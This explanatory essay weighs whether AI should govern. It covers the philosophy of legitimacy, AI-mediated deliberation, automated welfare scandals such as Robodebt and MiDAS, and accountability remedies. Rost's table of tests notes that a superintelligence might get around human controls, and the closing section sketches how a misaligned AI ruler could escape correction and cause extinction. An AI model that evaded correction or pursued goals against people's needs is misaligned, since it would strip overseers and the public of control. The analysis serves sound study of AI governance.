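The case for AI is strongest in frequent decisions with an agreed goal, quick feedback and mistakes that officials can reverse, such as checking whether an application is complete or ranking which restaurants to inspect first. Governments could randomly assign these cases to an AI or their own staff, and give the AI more authority if it does better. They should keep assigning some cases to staff afterwards, or they won't notice when people learn to game the AI.

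For forecasts, governments should already be using AI alongside good human forecasters. It costs little to ask, and officials can keep score.

Decisions about bail, sentencing and taxes require both prediction and a choice between values. AI can improve the prediction, but the evidence from courts suggests that its advice will change little unless officials have some reason to take it seriously. Requiring judges to explain each override might help, though it could also deter good judges from overriding the algorithm when their own decision would be better.

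The case for AI is weakest in war, financial crises and other rare emergencies. Nobody has shown whether AI handles these better or worse than leaders do, and governments can't repeat them enough times to find out.

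## Would rule by AI be legitimate if it governed well?

Suppose an AI system has made a country's laws for ten years and has governed better than any parliament did. Hospital waits are shorter, taxes are lower, and investigators find no bribery. Most people would agree that the system governs well, but whether it has a right to govern is a separate question, which philosophers call the question of legitimacy. Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they rarely engage with what political philosophers have written about it.

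### Why being right isn't enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the jump from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that a vote on a patient's treatment would be stupid, because the doctor knows better. But the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so a ruler who knows best still needs some other source of authority.

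Estlund distinguishes a government's authority from its legitimacy. If it has authority, its tax laws give people a moral duty to pay, and if it has legitimacy, it may rightly jail them when they don't. Both depend on how it makes its laws, and Estlund thinks the justification for giving anyone power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken point of view can still qualify, but a crazy or vicious one doesn't, so a racist can't block equal rights by objecting to them.

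Religion shows why people's views should count even when they are mistaken. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know what God wants. If knowledge alone gave authority, those leaders could rightly rule everyone who doubted them. Few believers would accept such rule if the true religion were not their own.

The AI's superiority would therefore have to be something no reasonable person could deny. Critics of expert rule don't have to prove their doubts correct. Estlund argues in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that economists have no claim to power if some citizens could reasonably doubt that they rule better. Citizens could likewise suspect that the company behind an AI had given it the company's politics. Someone could also agree that AI advice improves government but doubt that AI should govern alone, much as Estlund values education but opposes extra votes for the educated.

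This objection might weaken with time. If an AI had run excellent hospitals for fifty years, it could be unreasonable to doubt its ability to run them. It would still be reasonable to doubt that it strikes the right balance between hospitals and civil liberties, because people have no agreed measure of the right balance. Estlund's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that sets goals than against one that carries them out.

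Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance at finding good answers, in a way that people can recognise from any qualified point of view. Fairness alone isn't enough for him, since flipping a coin is also fair and much cheaper than an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convict the jury found guilty, even if he privately thinks the convict is innocent, but he would have no such duty if the verdict had been reached by coin flip.

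In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund adds that a government can have authority over people who never consented to it, if refusing consent would have been wrong. A supporter of AI rule could argue that it would be wrong to refuse an AI that would save thousands of lives. Estlund would reply that the AI's benefits must first be evident to every qualified point of view, so the dispute returns to what people may reasonably doubt.

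### The threat of algocracy

Danaher models his "threat of algocracy" on Estlund's argument, but he worries about software instead of a class of wise people. He thinks legitimacy depends both on a procedure's results and on how it treats people. A court that abused witnesses might reach more accurate verdicts, and a perfectly respectful court might reach terrible ones, and he finds neither acceptable. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

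1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks that if the state is going to coerce people based on software's choices, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind those choices, though not every technical detail. If a tax agency's software chooses whom to audit, for example, it isn't enough for people to know that the software looks for likely tax evaders.

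Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is free space, so very different products end up side by side. The purpose is clear and the system saves space, but workers can't find anything without the computer. He expects government to become similarly hard for people to understand. Companies and agencies keep their code secret, and even programmers often can't explain why their machine-learning systems produced a result. Each new algorithm also interacts with many older ones, so understanding one may not explain the decision.

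The first premise is probably too strong. Few people understand how their own tax bill is calculated, and Danaher concedes that citizens already rely on experts to explain public decisions. He regards this as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. But if legitimacy requires every citizen to understand public decisions, most existing governments are illegitimate too, and the argument gives no special reason to reject rule by AI. A weaker requirement would be that people whom citizens can choose and replace must understand a decision well enough to change it.

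#### Resistance

Resistance means blocking or dismantling these systems, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts that this would work, because devices that collect data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also doubts that it would be right, because an understaffed tax agency, for example, would catch fewer evaders without its software, leaving less money for public services.

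Resisting automation might also make some procedures less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities by leaving less room for officials' hidden biases. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into the code, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem.

#### Accommodation

Accommodation means keeping the algorithms and finding ways for people to stay involved. The most obvious way is human review, but Danaher doubts that reviewers could follow the most complex systems. If experts alone could follow them, citizens would have to trust those experts, which brings back epistocracy.

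He next considers drugs or implants that improve people's thinking. These might bring ordinary citizens up to the level of experts, but neither group could follow a system that processes billions of pieces of data. Citizens could also film officials and collect their own evidence, though a recording wouldn't explain an algorithm's reasoning.

Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that explains the other AIs. This has become much more realistic since Danaher wrote, because anyone can now paste an official letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. But most people can't build their own assistant, so they depend on whoever builds it. Danaher also draws a warning from the chess tournaments of the time, in which teams of humans and computers did best. Top players could make poor partners because they overruled the computer too often. If people get the best results by deferring to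 their assistants, the assistants won't make them more active citizens.

Lastly, people could merge their minds with the machines. Danaher finds this fanciful and points out that it might leave no separate individuals whose participation needed protecting. His best hope is combining legal review with enhancement, but he isn't optimistic that the enhancements would arrive in time.

### Do algorithms have duties?

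Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. A housing officer who refuses someone a flat without explanation wrongs that person, because she owed them a reason. An algorithm that did the same may not wrong them in this way, since it doesn't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to algorithms, and that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

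For most government by AI, this reply only moves the duty to someone else. If a council buys software to allocate flats, the council still owes applicants a reason, even if the software can't give one. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, draws a similar lesson from lectures by the philosopher Seth Lazar, which is that designing and managing such algorithms is a way of governing, so the people who do it must meet the standards for governing justly. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* would hold them to the standard of public reason, which means justifying a system on grounds that the people subject to it can reasonably accept.

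Explanations may not be enough to meet this duty. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that the usual ways of explaining algorithms promise to empower citizens but make them dependent on others. She wants explanations that help the public examine an algorithm's power and see who is responsible for it.

It is harder to move the duty when the AI itself holds final power. The people who presumably gave it that power may be dead sixty years later, and perhaps nobody alive can change the system. Then perhaps nobody violates a duty when the AI refuses to explain a law. But this doesn't make the AI legitimate, since a flood violates nobody's rights either, and nobody has a duty to obey a flood. If the AI can't owe its subjects anything, it is hard to see how it could have a right to their obedience. If it can owe them something, Danaher's argument applies to it.

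### The kind master

Republican philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) define freedom as having no master. An enslaved man whose master never beats him still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, which means having the power to interfere arbitrarily in another person's life, whether or not one uses it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that even a perfectly benevolent AI would, in this sense, dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

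Even if people were sure that a well-aligned AI would never change its mind, they would not be free under it, just as a slave isn't freed by being sure of his master's good character. Supporters would have a better argument if the AI were unable to interfere arbitrarily, however capable it became. Rost considers this a possible alternative to control by citizens, though nobody has shown how to do it. Supporters can also fairly compare the AI with real governments, which dominate people to some extent. The European Commission, for example, faces many formal checks, but Rost cites critics who think Europeans still lack effective ways to contest what it does.

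Non-domination is one of six tests that Rost sets for any AI with authority over people. Rost applies them to a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. In this case, humans can override the AI and must regularly renew its mandate, and the AI is at least trying to do what they asked.

| Test | What it asks | Problem with a superintelligence | What Rost thinks a solution needs |
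|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can its authority be justified to citizens? | Its reasoning may be beyond any human mind | New political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Overseers may be unable to judge its explanations | Mostly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to get around their controls | Technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
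| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | They may be able to do so only on paper | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | It does nearly everything better, so its job keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it fails? | Everything may depend on one system | Better institutions, perhaps with several AIs checking one another |

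Rost claims that several of these protections could fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, the other checks still work, because its governor has to answer questions from legislators and politicians can eventually replace him. With a superintelligence, each of these protections depends on whether the overseers can judge its work for themselves. If they can't, they can't follow its reasons, evaluate its answers or know when to contest a decision.

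Whether AI rule could be legitimate depends largely on why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. Better tools may solve the problem if people merely lack the means to inspect the reasoning, but they won't be enough if no human mind could follow it even with full access. A patient citizen can get through a difficult 200-page judgment, but Rost expects a superintelligence to reason in ways that no citizen could follow. Rost admits that the verdict on legitimacy would change if this turned out to be wrong.

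However, people can often check an answer they could never have found. If the treaty monitor reports a hidden missile silo, inspectors can visit the site, but they would have more trouble finding any silos it chose to leave out.

Another objection is that Rost takes the tests from democratic theory, so a ruler far beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions also get mixed results, and that central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test. This is a reasonable answer, but Rost treats failing any one test as enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that real institutions don't fully pass all six. A partial failure is therefore weak evidence against rule by AI unless the alternatives do better.

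### What if only results matter?

Pure instrumentalists think a government is legitimate to the extent that it produces good outcomes. They can fairly object that if AI rule would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, keeping elected government would mean letting those people die so that everyone else could participate. Each voter would also lose very little influence under AI rule, since one vote almost never decides an election.

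In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan tells Estlund that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's standard of acceptability is close to a circular defence of democracy. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan bases his reply to Estlund on taking power away from the incompetent rather than on any right of experts to hold it.

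In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff tries to resist expert rule without using Estlund's standard. He argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a way to make up for people's own shortcomings, such as unreliable judgment. That justification fails if obeying the expert exposes them to much the same problem. For example, someone who can't judge tax policy may be no better at judging which AI to obey.

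Results may also depend on who makes the decision. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reply doesn't block every form of expert rule, but notes that different procedures can make different options available. If a town votes for water rationing, its residents may follow the rules willingly. If an AI imposed a slightly better plan, it might need police to enforce it and could end up saving less water.

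Rost considers the argument from results the strongest case for AI rule, and finds its most promising version in the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz. According to Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Everyone has reason to avoid poison, so they do well to obey a food safety agency even if they know no chemistry. They must be able to judge the agency's record, though they don't have to understand its reasoning.

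Judging whether a superintelligence governs well could be difficult. It might change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the figures people use to judge it. If reported hospital waits halve, somebody other than the AI has to check whether patients are really getting treatment sooner. In an imaginary country where good government is assumed, this objection doesn't refute instrumentalists, who care only about results. But a real country would have to find out whether the AI governs well, so even instrumentalists have a reason to keep independent judges of its work.

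### AI that helps citizens decide

Supporters of democracy can still want competent government. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a defensible kind of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, that escapes Estlund's objections. An elected government could likewise use AI to govern more competently.

AI can also help citizens make their own decisions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues tested against human mediators. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that legitimate laws must come from discussion among free and equal citizens.

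Suppose a small group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately writes an opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which one language model drafts possible group statements and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

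The 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased than the human ones, and groups often moved closer to a shared view. Successful statements included dissenters' points along with the majority's opinion. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose demographics matched Britain's. But participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% expected from random choice. The result also shows which statements people like to endorse, and these aren't necessarily good policy.

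In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues consider AI mediation as a response to what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want to treat people equally, include as many as possible and have them think carefully, but struggle to do all three at once. A referendum includes everyone but doesn't make anyone think carefully, while a citizens' assembly gives a few hundred people time to think but leaves out the rest. An AI mediator could make careful discussion possible for far more people, because it doesn't need a trained human in every group.

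*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform participants. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that crime is rising, the machine could write a very popular statement about rising crime. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews more fundamental objections from philosophical critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for agreement may undermine the kind of discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what the machine maximises means choosing what discussion is for. For example, a group divided over abortion may learn more from a clear account of its disagreement than from a statement everyone can tolerate.

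Some software does provide such an account. Pol.is, which vTaiwan used, groups people by how they vote on one another's comments and so shows where they disagree. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that both tools still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion changes, and it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A busy nurse could then take part in a hundred debates a week, but she wouldn't have time to check what her representative had said in all of them.

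## What happens to accountability when decisions are automated?

Accountability means that decision-makers must give reasons for their decisions and face consequences that someone is able to impose. It depends on somebody finding out that a decision was wrong, and slow offices give people many chances to notice. Suppose a housing office is about to stop a woman's rent support because her file shows a second income. A clerk may notice that the income belongs to another woman with the same name. If he misses it, his supervisor may refuse to sign the letter. If the letter goes out, she has a month to reply before the money stops, and she can take her payslips to the counter.

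Software that compares the two records and stops the payment overnight saves a month and the cost of the clerk, the supervisor and the counter. It also removes every chance for someone to notice the mistake, refuse to act on it or appeal in time.

Automation also speeds up wrong decisions without speeding up their correction. A tribunal that can hear 5,000 appeals a year can keep up with an office that makes a few thousand disputed decisions a year. Software can make that many in an afternoon, while the tribunal's capacity stays the same.

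### Three benefit systems

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to identify people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. For example, a student might earn $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would seem to have claimed benefits while working.

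She then had to disprove the debt. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips more than five years old.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The error rate is hard to determine because some of these people may have been overpaid, and the method couldn't show which.

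Critics were loudly attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, but much of that was refunds and cancelled debts, so the victims were largely getting their own money back. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and taxpayers bore the cost of both agreements.

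Money couldn't repair all of the harm. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked it later. If officials found one error, such as a missing signature, they reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which the parents had already spent on childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they usually faced the largest debts. Officials refused affordable repayment plans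 to parents they suspected of malice or gross negligence, often for reporting late that a child had left daycare. These parents had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and those who couldn't risked losing their cars and homes.

More than 69,000 people applied for redress, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Eerste Kamer (2026), a document from the parliament's upper house, reports that by the end of 2025 the state had paid recognised victims over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 each. These payments imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents. Here too there is no reliable error rate. Senior tax officials talked of groups in which 80% of parents were in the wrong and 20% innocent, but the inquiry found no figures to support this.

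The national ombudsman exposed the treatment of a few hundred families in August 2017, but the "all or nothing" approach remained in place until late 2019. Officials finished assessing the claims for redress only at the end of 2025, so a parent whom the tax office wrongly pursued in 2012 could have waited thirteen years. Taxpayers paid the compensation, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

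#### MiDAS

Michigan has the best figures on errors. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part, or about 70% overall. The more famous figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

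According to the agency, most people in the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. The fraud findings were still a serious mistake, because the state had penalised these people as fraudsters.

Much of the error came from averaging wages, a shortcut that Australia would soon take too. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

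The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone after 22 months, but redress took much longer. In 2017 it began refunding $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement, paid by the state, received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then a state supreme court ruling had excluded everyone who first lost money before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims (MIRS News, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*).

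### Was it the algorithm's fault?

People often cite these cases as failures of algorithms, but much of the harm came from rules that people wrote and chose to enforce.

| System | Faults in the software or data | Faults in policy and law |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | It spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | People had to disprove their debts, and officials ignored doubts about whether the scheme was legal |
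| Dutch childcare benefits | A model that helped choose whom to check used nationality | The law had no hardship clause, officials demanded full repayment for small errors, and courts allowed it |
| MiDAS | It averaged wages over a quarter | The agency let a mismatch in wages count as fraud, and took money from some people without hearing them |

Robodebt's software used income averaging to calculate debts, as its designers intended. In its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commission calls income averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to establish what someone owes. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but the software made it 400,000 times, far faster than a clerk could have.

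The Dutch algorithm caused less of the harm than people often suppose. It was a self-learning model that flagged suspicious applications, which officials then checked by hand. A model that ignored nationality would have spread suspicion more fairly, but the parents it flagged would have faced the same penalties. Human investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a daycare provider, sometimes after finding no evidence of fraud there.

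In 2004, official advisers recommended a hardship clause that would let the benefits office make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because it thought an office handling so many payments should operate like a machine. Later the office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments, which gave it a reason to find mistakes even where there were none.

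The 2020 inquiry may understate the algorithm's role because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), covered both and found that flawed risk-based checks had made some groups more likely to come under suspicion, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. But it also blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

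### Fewer mistakes can do more harm

MiDAS is easy to judge because it was both inaccurate and hard to correct. But an automated system can do more harm than the officials it replaces even if it makes far fewer mistakes.

Suppose an agency decides a million cases a year. Its officials get 4% wrong, and each mistake takes three months to correct. That is 40,000 mistakes lasting a quarter of a year, or 10,000 person-years of wrongful harm. A machine then replaces the officials and gets only 1% wrong, but each mistake now takes three years to correct. That is 10,000 mistakes lasting three years, or 30,000 person-years, which is three times as much harm even though the machine makes a quarter as many mistakes.

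In general, the harm is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and the average time to correction. The machine makes a quarter as many mistakes, so the harm is equal if each mistake lasts four times as long, or one year. If the agency cut the machine's error rate to 0.5% but still took three years to correct mistakes, the harm would fall to 15,000 person-years. If it instead left the error rate at 1% and corrected mistakes in six months, the harm would fall to 5,000 person-years.

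Once both systems have been running for several years, 30,000 people at any moment are living with an uncorrected mistake under the machine, compared with 10,000 under the officials. A minister could easily miss this problem by looking only at new mistakes, which affect 10,000 people a year under the machine and 40,000 under the officials.

The calculation treats twelve people who each lose a month's rent as equivalent to one person who loses a year's. This probably makes the machine look better than it is, since someone can borrow a month's rent from her sister but may lose her home after a year. The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually corrects every mistake. But some harms, such as the shock of a fraud accusation, happen at the start and depend less on how long the mistake lasts. For those harms, the machine's lower error rate matters more.

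### Do the usual remedies work?

#### Human review

The most popular remedy is to have a person approve each decision. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes faulty software look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the software company shift blame to whoever approved the decision.

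One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

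Office incentives can have the same effect even when officials are not biased. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, points out that an official who overrides the system and is wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. Checking an answer properly may also take as long as working it out, which would cancel the saving that justified the software.

People don't always defer to computers. American judges, for example, often ignored the risk scores they were given. Judges may find it easier to disagree than a clerk with a daily quota would, because they are more independent.

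Michigan's figures suggest that human involvement helps but isn't enough. The agency reversed a far smaller share of findings when an investigator was involved, though it may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Even so, a 44% reversal rate is terrible for accusations of fraud.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can effectively oversee it. That evidence would then go to democratic review. An agency could test its reviewers by including 50 files with deliberate errors in every thousand. If the reviewers catch only five, the agency shouldn't count their signatures as a safeguard.

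#### Explanations

Danaher's worry about opacity fits the Dutch case well. Amnesty International (2021) describes how the tax authorities refused to clarify when parents asked what was wrong with their applications. Without an explanation, a parent might not know to supply a missing signature. Nobody outside the tax authorities could get meaningful information about the risk model either.

Robodebt was easy to understand because it simply divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and critics spent years publicly explaining what was wrong with it. An explanation helps when it states a fact that the person can dispute, such as "you earned $1,000 in the first two weeks of March", and when somebody has to listen to the answer.

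#### Appeals

Many people who are wrongly accused never appeal. In Michigan, 62,784 fraud cases from the MiDAS period were never appealed, and appeals resolved only 4,955, or about 7% of the total. The appeals system still couldn't keep up. FOX 17 (2016), citing a state audit, reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

Winning an appeal may not help anyone else. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. These first-level decisions didn't bind the department in other cases, so each cleared only one person's debt. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court made things worse by accepting full repayment for years, because officials then took its rulings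 to mean they had no choice.

Appeals would work better if the agency had to stop collecting while a case was open and, after losing several cases over the same method, had to review everyone that method had affected. The agency should also have to prove the debt, because a person who has lost both her income and her payslips would struggle to disprove it.

#### Audits

Outside auditors can find patterns that no single victim could see. The Dutch data protection authority found that the risk model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of dual nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters (EDPB, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*). But the two fines total less than 0.4% of the compensation bill and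 moved public money from one part of the state to another. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

Michigan's own review helped victims more, because the agency could reverse decisions as well as criticise them, but it came years late. An auditor who rechecked 500 random fraud findings in the first month would probably have found hundreds that were wrong, and could have stopped the system before most victims received a letter.

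#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these remedies legal duties. It classifies AI as high-risk if it decides whether people get, keep or must repay essential public benefits. Companies must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Agencies must assign trained staff with the authority to do so. People can also demand an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

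None of these duties for high-risk systems is in force yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Green's criticism applies, because knowing about the bias doesn't give a clerk more time for each file. A second gap is that the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The definition would probably cover the Dutch model, which learned from examples, but probably not the program that divides by 26, which harmed far more people.

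### Friction, and who prepares the file

Michael Livermore, a law professor, thinks better software can't solve the whole problem. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, his essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that liberal democracies depend on friction, meaning that officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay orders they oppose. He would reserve "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. He uses "algoarchy" for systems in which automation has removed the places where officials could resist, so that the few people at the top exercise power directly over everyone else.

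Under this distinction, a thousand isolated workers clicking "approve" could still be part of an algoarchy. They have formal control but cannot meet with colleagues to object. Livermore accepts that automated procurement may be defensible in a country as troubled by corruption as Albania. He adds that even contracts can be political, since a government may use them to bring a new community into public life, and software might not distinguish this from favouritism.

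Friction is a less reliable safeguard than Livermore suggests. The Dutch benefits system had ministers, judges and caseworkers, but for years few of them resisted what the others were doing. In Australia, officials ignored serious questions about whether Robodebt was legal. Friction is most useful before the government takes something from a person. It is mostly harmful when the government has to give it back, because it delays the correction of the state's mistakes, as in Michigan, where people waited until 2024 for a settlement.

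Niu's "Chancellor Trap" is the danger that rulers keep the right to decide while real power moves to whoever prepares their files. Niu draws it from Chinese history. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. But no single person could read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject any draft, but then he had to work out another answer, so he usually approved. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried messages gained power by choosing which ones arrived first.

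AI could both pick the documents an official sees and draft the reply. Under Albania's latest plan, Diella would have roughly the role the secretaries had, assembling each bidder's file while humans make the decision. An AI may have no ambitions of its own, but then the power passes to whoever sets its instructions, or decisions depend partly on quirks in its document ranking that nobody chose.

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. Digital governments may hide their failures or have fewer of them, and Niu concedes that the data can't show which. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the main estimate is borderline and the check that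 gives a clearer result uses only six countries. The historical argument is more persuasive because its mechanism can work without bad intentions, as long as the ruler is busy and the draft is well written.

Niu's remedies follow from that mechanism. The system should record which documents it found and which it left out, with a reason for each, so that an auditor can check whether it routinely drops evidence in people's favour. Serious decisions should include a compulsory pause and a written case against the draft. The people who judge whether a system is safe should be independent of those trying to improve its scores. These safeguards take time, so an agency that bought the software to save time will be tempted to switch them off.

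### When efficiency and accountability rise together

Speed conflicts less with accountability when claims are checked quickly, before a debt exists. Until 2011 the Dutch benefits office had such poor computers that it could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. This left honest families with unexpected debts. It also let a Bulgarian gang collect housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses, which provoked much of the later crackdown. Checking addresses before paying might have stopped the gang, and checking a family's hours with the daycare each month would have left parents with much smaller debts.

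Software also makes it easier to correct many mistakes at once. When one program misreads a rule, a search of the records can find everyone affected, whereas somebody would have to reopen every file if forty officials had each misread it in their own way. The government can then cancel all the debts with one decision, as the Australian government did in 2020. It could have done this years earlier, since Australian tribunals had already rejected the program's method.

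Agencies can also automate approvals and leave refusals to people. If a program approves the clear cases in a minute, clerks have more time for the doubtful ones, and nobody loses their rent money because of a mistaken data match. The government will overpay some people, so it needs random checks and a limit on how much it can later reclaim.

Such arrangements are unlikely to last if the agency gains from its mistakes, as the Dutch office did when it had to recoup the cost of its checks. A legislature could reverse the incentive by charging every wrongful debt to the agency's budget, with interest for each month it goes uncorrected. It could also require the agency to publish its average correction time alongside its error rate. Software companies can demonstrate a low error rate before the sale, but correction time depends on how many staff the agency keeps to answer calls.

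## Would it raise or lower the risk of extinction?

A plague that killed nine people in ten would not cause extinction, because it would leave about 800 million survivors, roughly the world's population in 1750. Anyone who argues that AI rule could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill everyone, including people who live on remote islands or grow their own food.

AI can also endanger people without governing them, for instance by helping a terrorist design a virus. The question here is whether putting AI in power makes extinction more or less likely than under elected governments with equally good AI. Critics worry about four things: an AI ruler with the wrong goal, institutions that no longer need people, a single error that affects every place at once, and rival states that delegate too much to AI to keep up with each other. Each would lead to extinction only through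 several steps, some much less plausible than others.

### An AI ruler with the wrong goal

Suppose a state lets an AI system set its goals and run its police, laboratories and power stations. Four things would have to happen before everyone died:

1. The system pursues something that conflicts with what people need.
2. People fail to correct or replace it.
3. It becomes able to run without human workers.
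4. It kills everyone, on purpose or as a side effect.

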